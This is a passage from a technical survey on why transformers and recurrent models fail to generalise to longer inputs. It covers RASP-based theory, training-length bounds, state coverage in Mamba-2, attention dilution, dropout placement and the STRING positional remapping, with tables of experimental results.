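Index hints came from a more general conjecture by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* The conjecture relies on RASP, a programming language whose instructions match what a transformer layer can do. An instruction either changes every token in the same way or gathers information from the earlier tokens that meet some condition. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP.

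The conjecture is that a transformer will probably extend to longer inputs if a RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on longer inputs. In copying, for example, this can depend on whether tokens repeat. To copy 7 4 9, a model that has just written 4 can find the earlier 4 and output the token after it. This rule works at any length if no token repeats, but it is ambiguous for 7 4 9 4 2, because 9 follows one 4 and 2 follows the other.

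*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists copying without repeats, counting, sorting and finding the most frequent token as tasks that have RASP-L programs and that models can generalise to longer inputs. Addition, parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) and copying with repeats have no known RASP-L program, and models trained on short examples of these tasks fail on longer ones. Addition does have a RASP-L program when index hints are added to its format.

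A counting experiment by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues separates the effect of longer problems from the effect of later positions. The model had to count from one number to another, and each training window contained many independent counts of up to 50 numbers. The trained model counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. It used learned absolute position vectors, but training on full windows had already covered the late positions, so only the length of the count was new.

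Zhou, Bradley and colleagues offer the conjecture to predict behaviour and don't claim that trained weights implement the programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn, because a large transformer with random weights starts out mixing many computations.

In 2025, Huang and colleagues made the conjecture precise for C-RASP, a language in which programs count the earlier tokens that meet a condition and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check that brackets balance by testing that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end. No C-RASP program can compute parity for inputs of every length. Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner, which picks the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to some length, eventually finds the right rule for any task in C-RASP.

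*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained models on formal-language strings of up to 200 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 500. The models stayed accurate on languages in C-RASP, but their accuracy on other languages fell as the strings got longer.

### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues prove that some finite training length is enough but don't give a number. Izzo and colleagues derive one for simple transformers. They ask how large N must be so that any two models that agree on all inputs up to length N nearly agree on every input. The two models can stand for the correct rule and the rule that training produced.

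Their argument replaces a long input with a short one that has the same effect. Suppose a head attends equally to all tokens, and the input has 3,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. The head outputs an average, and three zeros and a single one give the same average. If each model treats the long and the short input alike, and the two models agree on the short input, they must also agree on the long one. For models with one layer and limited numerical precision, the required N is at most of the order of the larger of two quantities. One is $2^{p/\gamma}$, and the other is

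$$\frac{\tau^2\,|\Sigma|^6\,\Delta^7\,L^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between the attention scores the models can produce, and L grows with the size of the models' weights. Position vectors repeat every Δ positions, |Σ| is the number of distinct tokens, τ is how far back distance affects attention, and ε is the permitted error. Halving ε quadruples the second quantity, and doubling Δ multiplies it by 128.

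This is an upper limit, so shorter inputs may be enough. The experiments support the direction of the effects but not the exact powers. For a fixed training length, the loss levelled off as inputs grew longer. It levelled off at a lower value when the training inputs were longer, and at a higher value when the task had a longer period.

A related result for average error assumes that short and long inputs resemble each other, and Izzo and colleagues explain why some such assumption is necessary. If short sequences contain only one set of tokens and long sequences only another, no bound on the training length is possible, because the switch could come at any length. They note a similar problem when token probabilities are close to zero rather than exactly zero. Index hints would have this problem if 100-digit sums needed letters that 40-digit sums never used. Zhou, Alon and colleagues avoided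 it by drawing consecutive hints for each training sum from an ordered set of 102 symbols, so that the short sums collectively used all of them.

The training length needed is harder to bound for deeper models. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from program size for C-RASP programs with two layers of counting, and so for transformers with at least two layers. Their proof turns equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs, and no general method can decide whether such equations have a solution. For transformers with fixed precision, as real ones have, they found that training strings whose length is exponential in the program's size are enough and sometimes necessary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also proves that if two fixed-precision transformers give the same outputs on all inputs up to a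 certain length, they give the same outputs on all longer inputs.

A guarantee of this kind can require an impractical amount of data. Parity on strings with at most k ones is in C-RASP for every fixed k, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalise to longer strings. In practice they fail at k = 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain this with a bound on the number of training examples that grows exponentially with k. Their bound grows only polynomially for checking whether a string has more than k ones, and models generalised much better on that task.

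All of these results assume a learner that fits the short inputs perfectly. They do not account for gradient descent, which may not find the right rule even when the data are sufficient to identify it.

### Answers that depend on a few tokens

In the worked sum, the tens digit depended on five earlier tokens: the two tens digits and the three digits of the ones column. In a reversed sum of any length, each digit of the answer depends on at most five earlier tokens. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 4444 + 5555 = 9999, but changing the last 5 to a 6 gives 10000. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that reversing the digits helped with every encoding they tested.

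In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) model data in which the answer depends on only k tokens, at varying positions, and all other tokens are random filler. They prove that a simplified attention head that has learned from short sequences also succeeds on longer ones, as long as k doesn't grow with length. In their experiments, performance on longer inputs improved steadily as k became smaller.

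The proof also assumes locality, meaning that the head combines only tokens within a limited distance of each other. Addition breaks this assumption, because matching digits move apart as the numbers get longer. Position coupling solves the problem by giving matching tokens the same position index. In 743+582=236, written with the ones digits first, the ones digits 7, 5 and 2 would all have index 1, the tens digits index 2 and the hundreds digits index 3. Golowich and colleagues show that an idealised form of coupling makes the locality assumption unnecessary. They note that the technique has let transformers add numbers many times longer than those in training. Longer sums still use higher indices, so training has to include those indices too, for example by starting the count at a higher number in some short sums.

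### A test of seven theories

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories, including C-RASP, with experiments in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained transformers on problems of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They trained 135 models per task, covering three model sizes, nine position encodings and five random seeds. A task counted as solved if at least one model scored above 90% at every size, on a scale where chance is 0%.

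C-RASP made correct predictions for 13 of 16 tasks, compared with 10 for the next best theory. The table shows some of the tasks.

| Task | C-RASP prediction | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Are most of the bits 1? | Easy | Solved |
| Parity | Hard | Failed |
| Binary addition | Hard | Failed |
| One type of bracket, any depth | Easy | Solved by 1 of 135 models |
| One type of bracket, limited depth | Easy | Failed |
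| Two types of bracket, limited depth | Easy | Failed |
| Find the last token's earlier occurrence and output what followed | Hard | Solved in 5 of 27 configurations |
| The same lookup, two or three times in a row | Hard | Failed |

C-RASP gets the single lookup wrong because its programs can only average over earlier tokens, while real attention can select a token by its content. Results also depended on the positional encoding, and no single choice worked for every task. Relative encodings succeeded on the single lookup, but only a model without any positional encoding solved brackets of unlimited depth.

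Some of these failures occur even on inputs no longer than those in training. With 65,536 training examples of size 8, the models were only 50% to 59% accurate on the parity examples they had trained on, so the difficulty lies in optimisation. Models also learned binary addition only for small sizes, and their results improved with more data and varied widely between seeds. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) also notes that ordinary transformers struggle to extend binary addition to longer inputs without index hints.

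These results are for models that answer in one pass. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved most of the tasks up to size 128 when it could reason in writing first, though binary addition was still among the exceptions.

### Shifting what happens at each position

Longer inputs introduce both new positions and new distances between related tokens. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) separated the two by keeping every input at 256 tokens. A control token marks the ten tokens before it, random tokens follow, and after a second control token the model must repeat the marked tokens. The gap was 15 to 25 tokens in training and up to 120 in the tests.

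All the models did well at the trained gaps. Outside that range, accuracy fell fastest with RoPE, more slowly with ALiBi, and slowest without any position encoding. Attention in a 256-token window already covers all these distances, so unseen angles can't explain RoPE's result. The models had never needed to copy across these distances during training. RoPE had generalised well in the fixed-distance task, where a head could learn one distance and keep using it.

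Models trained on gaps of up to 50 tokens could copy over longer untrained gaps than models trained on gaps of up to 5, but the gain was less than proportional to the increase in trained gap length. Nevermann and Gros report the best of five runs in each case. They also found that small models without a position encoding had trouble with the task even at the trained distances.

In longer sums, the same position can also contain a different kind of digit. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the form 49+07=056. These include every combination of two digits and a carry that a longer sum can require. With learned absolute vectors, accuracy fell from 92% to 0.08% when each number in the same sums had an extra leading zero, as in 049+007=0056.

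The longer format does use a few untrained position vectors. But models with other encodings also scored near zero, as did one with no position encoding, although that model had barely learned the original sums. Training on both formats raised accuracy on the longer one to 44% but lowered it on the original one from 92% to 59%.

Even then, the models failed on real three-digit sums. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit of every training answer was 0 or 1, and the models used it as a marker for a carry. Shintani added examples that targeted this error to the training of models with a different encoding, which had also trained on both formats. Accuracy rose from below 1% to between 2.5% and 4.5%, while the same amount of repeated data left it at about 1% or less. A later round of examples, which paired correct upper digits with the right lower ones, raised accuracy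 to between 54% and 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for a control. The controls had the same number of extra examples, so the difference in accuracy came from the content of the data.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, measured this kind of shift directly. Their models receive a list of k operations, such as sorting a string and then keeping only its vowels, followed by the string itself. The test uses lists that never occur in training. Let $T_j$ be the operation in place j. The size of the shift is

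$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average logarithm of the ratio between test and training probabilities, weighted by the test probabilities. Suppose the first operation is sorting in 90% of training lists and filtering in 10%. If each comes first in 50% of test lists, the divergence at that position is 0.51. If the test reverses the training proportions, it is 1.76. If filtering never comes first in training but does in the test, it is infinite.

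Accuracy fell steadily as $D_{\text{pos}}$ increased, both for models that output only the final string and for models that wrote out every intermediate string. Among models that wrote out the intermediate strings, those with absolute encodings were more sensitive to the shift than those with relative encodings. This is good evidence that position affects accuracy, because the same operations occur in training and test and only their positions change.

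But training on all the relevant positions is not always enough. When the operations were random one-to-one substitutions of characters, models that output only the final string had zero accuracy on new lists, even when the lists were split randomly between training and test. With ordinary string operations, their accuracy was 70% if every test list had the same overall effect as some training list, and 4% if none did. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that these models had mostly learned the effects of whole lists, a form of shortcut learning.

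### When only one of two models extends

The training distribution alone can't explain the results of Zhou, Alon and colleagues on addition. They trained ten models with FIRE on the same sums in the same order, varying only the initial weights. All ten reached near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy at the trained lengths, but on longer sums some were nearly perfect and others did much worse. Results also varied widely across another 15 runs, which combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders. The models had trained with randomised positions and the full set of hints, so gaps in their coverage of positions or labels don't explain why only some did well on longer sums.

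All of these models face the same shift from 40 to 100 digits, so it can't explain the differences between them. Those differences are possible because training corrects any rule that gives wrong answers up to 40 digits, but errors that a rule makes only on longer sums don't affect the training loss. The initial weights and the order of the data then help determine which rule a model learns. If this is right, longer training inputs should reduce the differences between runs. Results on the counting task are consistent with this, since models trained on counts of at least 60 numbers were almost perfect up to 150, but a direct test would have to compare many seeds at each training length.

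Architecture also affects which rule a model learns. *Rational Transductors* (2026) gave a transformer an additional internal state that can store the carry and trained it on sums of 10 to 40 digits. The model learned the exact procedure for addition and was tested on sums of up to 1,000 digits. The ordinary transformer it was compared with used a learned vector for each of 5,000 positions, and training on such short sums left most of these vectors untrained. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of storing the carry from the effect of the untrained vectors.

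## Internal states at late positions in recurrent models and transformers

Recurrent models need no position encoding, because they update their state one token at a time:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. The matrix $A_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ controls what the new token adds, and $C_t$ controls what the model reads out. The model retains information about the prefix only in $h_t$. Current designs such as Mamba-2, RWKV and gated linear attention (GLA) differ mainly in how they compute the three matrices.

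A recurrent model can run past its training window without using an untrained position vector or an unseen rotation angle, but its loss can still rise sharply there. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured perplexity at each position on the Pile, a large public corpus, for the released Mamba-2 models, whose training window is 2,048 tokens. Perplexity diverged past the window. GLA and RWKV-v6 models with short training windows failed in the same way.

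### States that training never reaches

Training starts from a zero state and stops at the end of the window, so it covers only the states that the model reaches within that window. The *unexplored states hypothesis* of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu is that longer sequences produce states with a different distribution, and that a model with enough training overfits to the states reached in training and performs badly on the others.

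A state consisting of a single number shows how its distribution can change when the rule stays the same. Suppose $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, where the inputs are independent and have variance 1. Starting from zero, the variance after t steps is

$$\operatorname{Var}(h_t) = \frac{1-a^{2t}}{1-a^2}$$

With a = 0.999, the standard deviation grows by less than 1% between steps 2,048 and 8,192. With a = 0.9999, it grows by 55% over the same steps. So if the influence of earlier inputs decays slowly, a model's state can still be growing when the training window ends.

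In the Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. If a state accumulated independent noise without decay, its standard deviation would grow with the square root of position and exactly double over that range. Text is not independent noise, so the match may be a coincidence. Only some heads in some layers showed this growth, and most stayed stable.

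The text at these late positions can be ordinary. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu assume that tokens have much the same distribution at two distant positions, so of the two inputs to each prediction, $x_t$ and $h_t$, only the state $h_t$ is unfamiliar. Checking the documents for unusual content would find nothing. Whether position 8,192 is out-of-distribution also depends on the model's weights. A second model trained on the same data might forget faster, and its state at that position would then be in-distribution. With learned position vectors, by contrast, the training lengths alone determine which positions are new.

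### Longer windows and longer training

If the hypothesis is right, longer training windows should help, because they cover more states. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained Mamba-2 and GLA models from scratch with several window lengths. Models trained with longer windows performed better at positions beyond the window, though larger models needed longer windows.

The amount of training mattered too. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters and a 1,024-token window began to fail past its window only after training on more than roughly 13 billion tokens. That is about 7.5 times the amount recommended by the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 estimate of how much data makes the best use of a given compute budget. Training continued to 34 billion tokens, or 20 times the recommended amount.

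The model handled late states at early checkpoints and failed on them only later in training. The architecture was the same throughout, which is evidence against a purely architectural cause. Training had not covered late states at the early checkpoints either, so missing coverage is not enough to cause the failure. The model's way of reading its state may become too specialised as training goes on, or the model may learn to forget more slowly, so that its late states become less like those seen in training. Measuring the spread of the state at successive checkpoints would help to distinguish these explanations.

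### Effective remembrance

A recurrent model would do reasonably well on long inputs if it could drop everything except the last 2,048 tokens, because it would then be processing a sequence of familiar length. It has no straightforward way to do this, since old and new tokens are mixed in one state. To measure how much the old tokens still matter, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare the model's prediction from the whole context with its prediction after the first t tokens have been cut off:

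$$\text{EffRem}_T(t) = d\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{0:T}),\; q(\cdot \mid x_{t:T})\big)$$

Here q is the predicted distribution over the next token and d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the whole context gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the shortened context gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, effective remembrance is 0.2. A value of 0 means the missing tokens did not change the prediction, and 1 is the maximum.

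They set T to 8,192, four times the training window. In ordinary text, the first tokens should hardly affect a prediction so far away. For the released Mamba-2 models, however, the curve jumped as soon as a few of the first tokens were missing. They suggest that a model whose state always starts at zero uses its first tokens to move the state quickly away from zero, and so overfits to those tokens. A model that made good use of an early passage would also have a high value, but here the high value points to a fault because the same models also predict badly at these positions.

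### Four starting states

If unfamiliar states cause the failure, starting the training sequences from realistic late states should fix it, even without making the sequences longer. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried four kinds of starting state on the released Mamba-2 models, training each model for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of its pretraining budget.

| Method | Starting state in training | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
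|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Independent random numbers, with the same variance everywhere | Slightly better | Fails | Fails |
| Fitted noise | Independent random numbers, with the mean and variance of each head's final states | Much better | Much better | Fails |
| State passing | The final state of an unrelated sequence | Works to 32K | Works to 32K | Works to 32K |
| Truncated backpropagation through time | The final state of the preceding chunk of the same text | Works to 32K | Works to 32K | Works to 32K |

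The method worked better when the starting states more closely resembled those the model actually reaches. Fitted noise matches each head's mean and variance but not the dependencies between the numbers in the state, which Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suspect are stronger in the largest model. The noise runs had as many extra training steps as the others, so the extra training alone can't explain the improvement.

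Truncated backpropagation through time cuts a long text into chunks and passes the state from each chunk to the next, but doesn't pass gradients back between chunks. State passing did about as well with a state left over from unrelated text. The benefit therefore came from the state itself and did not require training on long documents.

State passing can still produce states with a long history, because each batch starts from the final states of the previous one. The state resets to zero with a probability of 10%, so a run between resets averages ten sequences, or about 20,000 tokens. The model therefore trains on states it produced itself, much as some other methods train a model on its own outputs.

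State passing extended models from a 2K window to 128K in 500 steps. Most of these runs were much shorter than 128K, but with state passing the spread of the state hardly changed after position 2,048, so later positions had a spread close to what the model had already seen. The method therefore worked at least partly by changing how the state evolves. Effective remembrance also fell for distant tokens and increased gradually from there towards recent ones.

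*Mamba Modulation* (2025) links the failure to the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which determine how fast each part of the state decays, and to a state norm that diverges on long inputs. Its remedy is to rescale the eigenvalues after training. The two accounts agree that slow decay can carry the state outside the range it had in training. But in Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's experiments, the state-passing model had a larger state norm than the original at almost every position and still worked, so a large norm is harmless if the model has trained with it.

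As with YaRN, good perplexity at 128K doesn't show that the model uses all of that text, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu hid a five-digit number in filler text and asked for it at the end. After fine-tuning with fitted noise on 2,048-token sequences, the 780M model found the number every time in inputs of 256K. The gain was smaller for copying random strings. In a small model trained on strings of 50 to 100 tokens, state passing raised the share of characters copied correctly at length 300 from 27% to 47%. A state of fixed size can also hold only a limited amount of information, however well training covers the values it can take. *To Infinity and Beyond* proves that state space models, the family that includes Mamba, can't accurately solve any generation task that is long enough in a formal sense, unless they can use external tools.

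Some recurrent models need no special training for long inputs. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (2026) describes models trained on sequences of 5 to 20 digits to keep a running sum modulo 10. Models from six of ten random seeds were still 100% accurate at 100,000 times the training length. This fits the hypothesis, because the task has only ten states and short sequences can reach all of them. The other four models applied consistent but wrong rules, and the accuracy of one fell to 67.6% after about 2,700 tokens and stayed there. A model may therefore fail to learn the right update even when training covers every state the task needs.

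*On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) reports another exception. Its models learn to predict the behaviour of unknown linear systems from sequences of 30 steps. On sequences of 50 steps, a state space model's error stayed fairly stable, while a GPT-2 model's error clearly rose. GPT-2 normally uses learned position vectors, so untrained vectors at later positions may explain much of its error, and the comparison is weak evidence about internal states in transformers.

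### Vanishing variance in attention outputs

A transformer has no running state, but the output of an attention head is an average over the prefix, and averages change as the number of tokens grows. Suppose that a head attends equally to N tokens, and that one feature of their value vectors is independent from token to token with mean 0 and variance σ². Independent variances add up, so

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\Big) = \frac{1}{N^2}\cdot N\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

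The standard deviation is σ/4 for 16 tokens and σ/128 for 16,384. The layers that process this output then receive numbers much closer to zero than any in training, even if every token appeared in training.

Real attention heads don't weight all tokens equally, but *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that softmax weights spread out towards uniform as the input grows if the scores stay within fixed bounds. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) prove in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* that, for independent tokens whose values average zero, the variance of each output feature of any softmax head tends to zero as the input grows.

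They also measured the effect in the first layer of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. With random tokens and no position encoding, the standard deviation fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, as in the derivation. With ordinary sentences and the usual position encoding, it still fell clearly. These measurements show the shrinkage in a real model but don't connect it to errors. If a model's training window is long, much of the shrinkage also occurs at positions already covered in training.

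To study the errors, Li and colleagues trained a single attention head on two tasks in which the order of the items doesn't matter, so position encodings play no part. The tasks were to retrieve the item with the largest value and to look up the value stored under a key. The training inputs had at most 16 items. Half of the models applied layer normalisation to the attention output vector, which subtracts the mean of the vector's features, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over 100 seeds.

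| Items | Largest value | With normalisation | Lookup | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| 1,024 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 67.6 | 71.7 |
| 4,096 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 44.1 |
| 16,384 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 17.8 | 22.4 |

The gains are reliable but small compared with the losses, so the change of scale probably explains only a little of the failure. Dilution shrinks the target's contribution to the output roughly as 1/N, but it shrinks the random contribution of the rest only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Normalisation enlarges both by the same factor, so the target's contribution remains just as small relative to the rest.

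Training on longer inputs helped much more than normalisation. When Li and colleagues gradually raised the training length to 256 items, lookup accuracy at 16,384 items was 77.8% without normalisation and 82.6% with it. They caution that their conclusions may not carry over fully to models with many layers and heads. Most transformers already use layer normalisation, though not directly after attention.

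Rescaling can help more when all the relevant contributions shrink together. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) study a task in which the model must give equal probability to every token that is absent from its input. When the model attends equally to s tokens, each present token lowers its own score by an amount proportional to 1/s. They prove that if such a model separates absent from present tokens by a margin C at lengths 1 and 2, and meets a balance condition, its margin at length s is 2C/s. With C = 10, an absent token is at least 22,000 times as probable as a present one at length 2, but the guaranteed ratio at length 20 is only 2.7. The model still scores absent tokens above present ones at every length, but by a shrinking margin. Normalising the attention output can restore the margin, and Zsámboki and colleagues report that it helped on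 this task and on several formal languages.

### Overfitting to the training length

Transformers can also get worse on long inputs as they train. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models with a 2K window on 40 billion tokens, or about 80,000 steps. Some heads used ALiBi and others used no position encoding, so longer inputs introduced no untrained position vectors or rotation angles. They tested the models on RULER, a set of retrieval and related long-input tasks, at lengths of 4K to 8K.

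With weight decay, the score peaked at around 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then fell. Without weight decay, the peak was 55% higher and came at 44,000 steps, but by the end of training the score had dropped to almost half its maximum. These curves come from the best of three seeds in each setting, so even the most successful runs deteriorated.

Vasylenko and colleagues call this length-based overfitting and tried to prevent it with dropout. During training, dropout sets a random share p of a vector's components to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p), which keeps the mean the same. Transformers usually apply it to a layer's output, before the normalisation that precedes the next layer. This normalisation divides by the root mean square, which dropout has raised. The mean that reaches the next layer in training is therefore smaller than in use, by a factor of about

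$$\Big(1+\frac{p}{1-p}\,\kappa\Big)^{-1/2}$$

where κ is the mean square of the part that dropout acts on, divided by that of the whole vector. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, the factor is 0.91. The usual placement thus creates a mismatch between training and use at every position. Applying dropout after the normalisation preserves the mean. A variant called VPAD (variance-preserving affine dropout) also removes most of the remaining mismatch in variance.

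The table shows RULER scores for softmax and for a sparse kind of attention that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

| Attention | Regularisation | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Weight decay | 40.4 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Softmax | VPAD | 44.2 | 34.8 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Sparse | Weight decay | 44.0 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Sparse | VPAD | 48.1 | 37.3 | 21.6 | 13.5 |

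Sparse attention alone raises the score at 4K from 3.1 to 20.9, which suggests that dilution causes part of the failure. Regularisation with softmax raises it to 34.8, so much of the failure can be avoided without replacing softmax. The VPAD models had no weight decay, and both changes contribute to the difference.

It is less clear why weight decay should hurt. Zsámboki and colleagues suggest that it may do so by keeping the contributions of individual tokens small, which leaves only a small margin against dilution. They expected dropout to counteract this by training random parts of the network to work without the rest. In their experiments, the best models for large increases in length on the absent-token task often used more dropout, but dropout gave no significant improvement in a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Zhou, Alon and colleagues had found that a dropout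 rate of 0.2 severely harmed their addition models on longer sums. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute that result to the usual placement of dropout, which did much worse than their own placement on language models, but only a new addition experiment could confirm this explanation.

VPAD also helps recurrent models. Vasylenko and colleagues trained 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 models with a 1K window and asked them to find a number in a 4K text. The models scored 1.1% with or without weight decay and 30.2% with VPAD. Dropout leaves the starting state at zero, but its noise enters every update and may lead the models to visit a wider range of states during training, so the result fits both the unexplored states hypothesis and a more general account of overfitting.

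Their largest transformer experiment used a checkpoint of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, that had been trained only on 4K windows. They changed both its attention and its regularisation. They limited attention in the layers with RoPE to the last 4,096 tokens, so that those layers would not encounter distances unseen in training, while the layers without a position encoding still attended to the full context. They then trained the model on another billion tokens in 4K windows, which took about 1,000 steps.

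| SmolLM3 version | Number retrieval at 4K | 8K | 16K | 256K | RULER at 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 0.1 |
| Sliding window, no further training | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0.5 |
| Sliding window, trained without dropout | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 |
| Sliding window, dropout before normalisation | 100 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 |
| Sliding window, dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 |

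The dropout rate was 0.3 in both cases. Removing the unseen distances made almost no difference by itself, so something else was also wrong at 8K. Correctly placed dropout fixed retrieval completely but lowered the RULER score within the window by 9 points. However, all the dropout runs used the sliding window, so they don't show that dropout would have worked with the original attention.

Without further training, Vasylenko and colleagues also averaged the weights of ten checkpoints from SmolLM3's pretraining and added the sliding window. The averaged model retrieved the number 41.2% of the time at 8K, where the final checkpoint scored zero. Both models had the same training data, which did not include longer windows, so the failure depended on the particular weights training ended with.

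Training on long sequences still works better within the lengths it covers. On a test of learning from many examples in the prompt, the released SmolLM3, which was trained on about 100 billion more tokens than this checkpoint, scored 78.2 at 64K but 4.6 at 128K. A sliding-window model with VPAD and length-dependent scaling of its attention scores, trained on 1.5 billion additional tokens in 8K windows, scored 72.8 at 64K, 74.1 at 128K and 76.2 at 512K. With YaRN, the released model scored 83.3 at 128K but only 57.4 at 512K.

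## Long distances that are rare in pretraining text

Many models fail even on inputs well inside their training window. On RULER, a model's effective context length is the longest input on which it scores above Llama 2's result at 4K. An and colleagues list effective lengths of 64K for Llama 3.1 70B, which has a 128K window, 32K for Yi 34B, which has a 200K window, and 16K for a version of Llama 3 70B with a million-token window.

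Every distance within the training window occurs in training, but An and colleagues first proposed in 2024 that the long ones are too rare for a model to learn to use them.

### Counting pairs of tokens by distance

A token has a partner i places back only if at least i tokens come before it. A sequence of |s| tokens therefore contains |s| − i pairs at distance i, or none if it is too short. Summed over all training sequences in the corpus C, the count is

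$$f(i) = \sum_{s \in C} \max(|s| - i,\, 0)$$

In a full sequence of 2,048 tokens, distance 0 (a token paired with itself) occurs 2,048 times and distance 2,047 occurs once. Of the 2,048 × 2,049 / 2 = 2,098,176 pairs, 524,800 (25%) are at least 1,024 tokens apart and 131,328 (6%) are at least 1,536 apart. In any long, full window, about $(1-x)^2$ of the pairs are separated by more than a fraction x of the window's length, so the longest third of the distances contain about 11% of the pairs.

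An and colleagues measured the distances between token pairs in SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens, using a 2,048-token window. Under 20% of the pairs were at least 1,024 tokens apart, and under 5% were at least 1,536 apart. Most of the skew therefore arises because any sequence has fewer pairs at longer distances, and short documents add only a little. A 512-token document has a quarter as many tokens as a full window but only a sixteenth as many pairs, so it has little effect on the totals. If sequence lengths were spread evenly from 0 to 2,048, the shares would be only about 12.5% and 1.6%.

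The same formula for f(i) also gives the number of predictions that the model makes from at least i tokens of context, because a token has a partner i places back exactly when at least i tokens come before it. A corpus with few long distances therefore has few long prefixes too, and f(i) doesn't show which shortage matters.

### Two models with equal exposure

An and colleagues tested their idea on the two models they had pretrained, one with a 2K window and one with a 4K window. Both had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens of SlimPajama. After every 10 billion tokens, they measured each model's effective context length with their test of four hidden numbers.

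The 2K and 4K models both began to find the numbers after about 50 billion tokens and reached an effective length of 1,024 after about 300 billion. The 4K model reached 1.4K after 400 billion tokens, while the 2K model needed about 1 trillion.

This is roughly what we would expect from counting token pairs. A full 2K window has 648 pairs at a distance of 1,400 for its 2,048 tokens, and a full 4K window has 2,696 for its 4,096 tokens. The 4K model is trained on this distance about 2.1 times as often per token, and the 2K model needed about 2.5 times as many tokens. When An and colleagues plotted effective length against exposure, the two models' curves lined up. Both models reached an effective length of 1,280 after about 100 billion exposures to that distance.

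The match suggests that exposure predicts effective length better than total training does, because the 2K model had trained on more tokens by then. But it comes from only two small models, and within each model exposure and total training grow together. Longer tests are also harder, because the model must find the numbers in more filler. Since f(1280) also counts predictions with at least 1,280 tokens of context, the curves would match just as well if the failures came from too little practice with long prefixes.

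A distance that has occurred 100 billion times is rare only compared with shorter distances, and these models had many examples to learn from. One possible reason they still handle it poorly is that the distant token is irrelevant to the prediction in most of these pairs, so only a small fraction of the examples are useful.

### STRING on nine tokens

If rare distances cause the failure, replacing them with common ones at test time should help without further training. An and colleagues' method, STRING (shifted rotary position embedding), changes the distances that RoPE uses but not the text or the weights.

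Take a window of nine tokens. The distances from the last token to each token in the window, starting with the first, are

8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0

Suppose that 6, 7 and 8 are rare. STRING subtracts an offset S = 3 from every distance of at least 3, which gives

5 4 3 2 1 0 2 1 0

No distance is now longer than 5. But the token three places back has the same distance as the last token itself, which would disrupt the use of nearby words. STRING therefore adds a small constant W to the shifted distances. For a token at position m and an earlier one at n, the new distance is

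$$P'(m,n) = \begin{cases} m-n-S+W & \text{if } m-n \ge S \\ m-n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

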